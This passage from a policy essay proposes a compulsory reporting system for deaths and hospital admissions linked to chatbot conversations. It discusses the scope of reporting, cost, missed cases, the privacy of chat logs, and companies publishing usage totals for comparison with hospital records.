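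If the law required a report whenever a user became psychotic, coincidences could easily outnumber the informative cases and make the reporting system useless. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later. But a narrow set would leave out the ordinary complaints that disproportionality analysis needs for comparison. One solution would be to accept complaints of every kind from the public, but make companies report only the deaths and hospital admissions they learn about in which the user had discussed the crisis with the chatbot. Companies should have to report these cases whether or not they accept any blame.

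Cost is a weaker objection, at least for a narrow system. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that compulsory reporting of American cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, but that programme covers a large part of the economy. If a reporting system for chatbots received 10,000 serious reports a year and a trained assessor spent two hours on each, it would need about 12 full-time staff. Following up the most informative cases with doctors and relatives would cost more per case, but assessors would use those follow-ups to fill the gaps in the table.

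Compulsory reporting will still miss cases. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance is sometimes low even for vaccine reactions that the law requires people to report. A company also can't report a death that nobody tells it about.

Privacy is the hardest problem. An assessor could answer more questions from a complete chat log than from any form, but the log may contain things the user never told anyone, along with other people's secrets. Removing the user's name does little to protect their identity when newspapers have reported the town and date of death. Aviation offers a partial model, because NASA collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator. For chatbots, the company could preserve the log as soon as it receives a report, and the user or family could decide whether trained assessors may read it. Researchers would receive only the assessors' answers, such as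 the date the belief first appeared. The assessors would need to be independent of the company, since they would be judging its product.

Chatbot companies could supply the missing denominator, total use, without releasing private messages. They could publish monthly hours of conversation by country, age group and model version, much as self-driving companies in California already have to report their mileage. They could also publish how many people use a chatbot for more than three hours a day or regularly after midnight. Researchers could combine these totals with hospital records to see whether psychosis became more common in the places and age groups where heavy use grew fastest, though the totals would not show whether heavy users were already ill.
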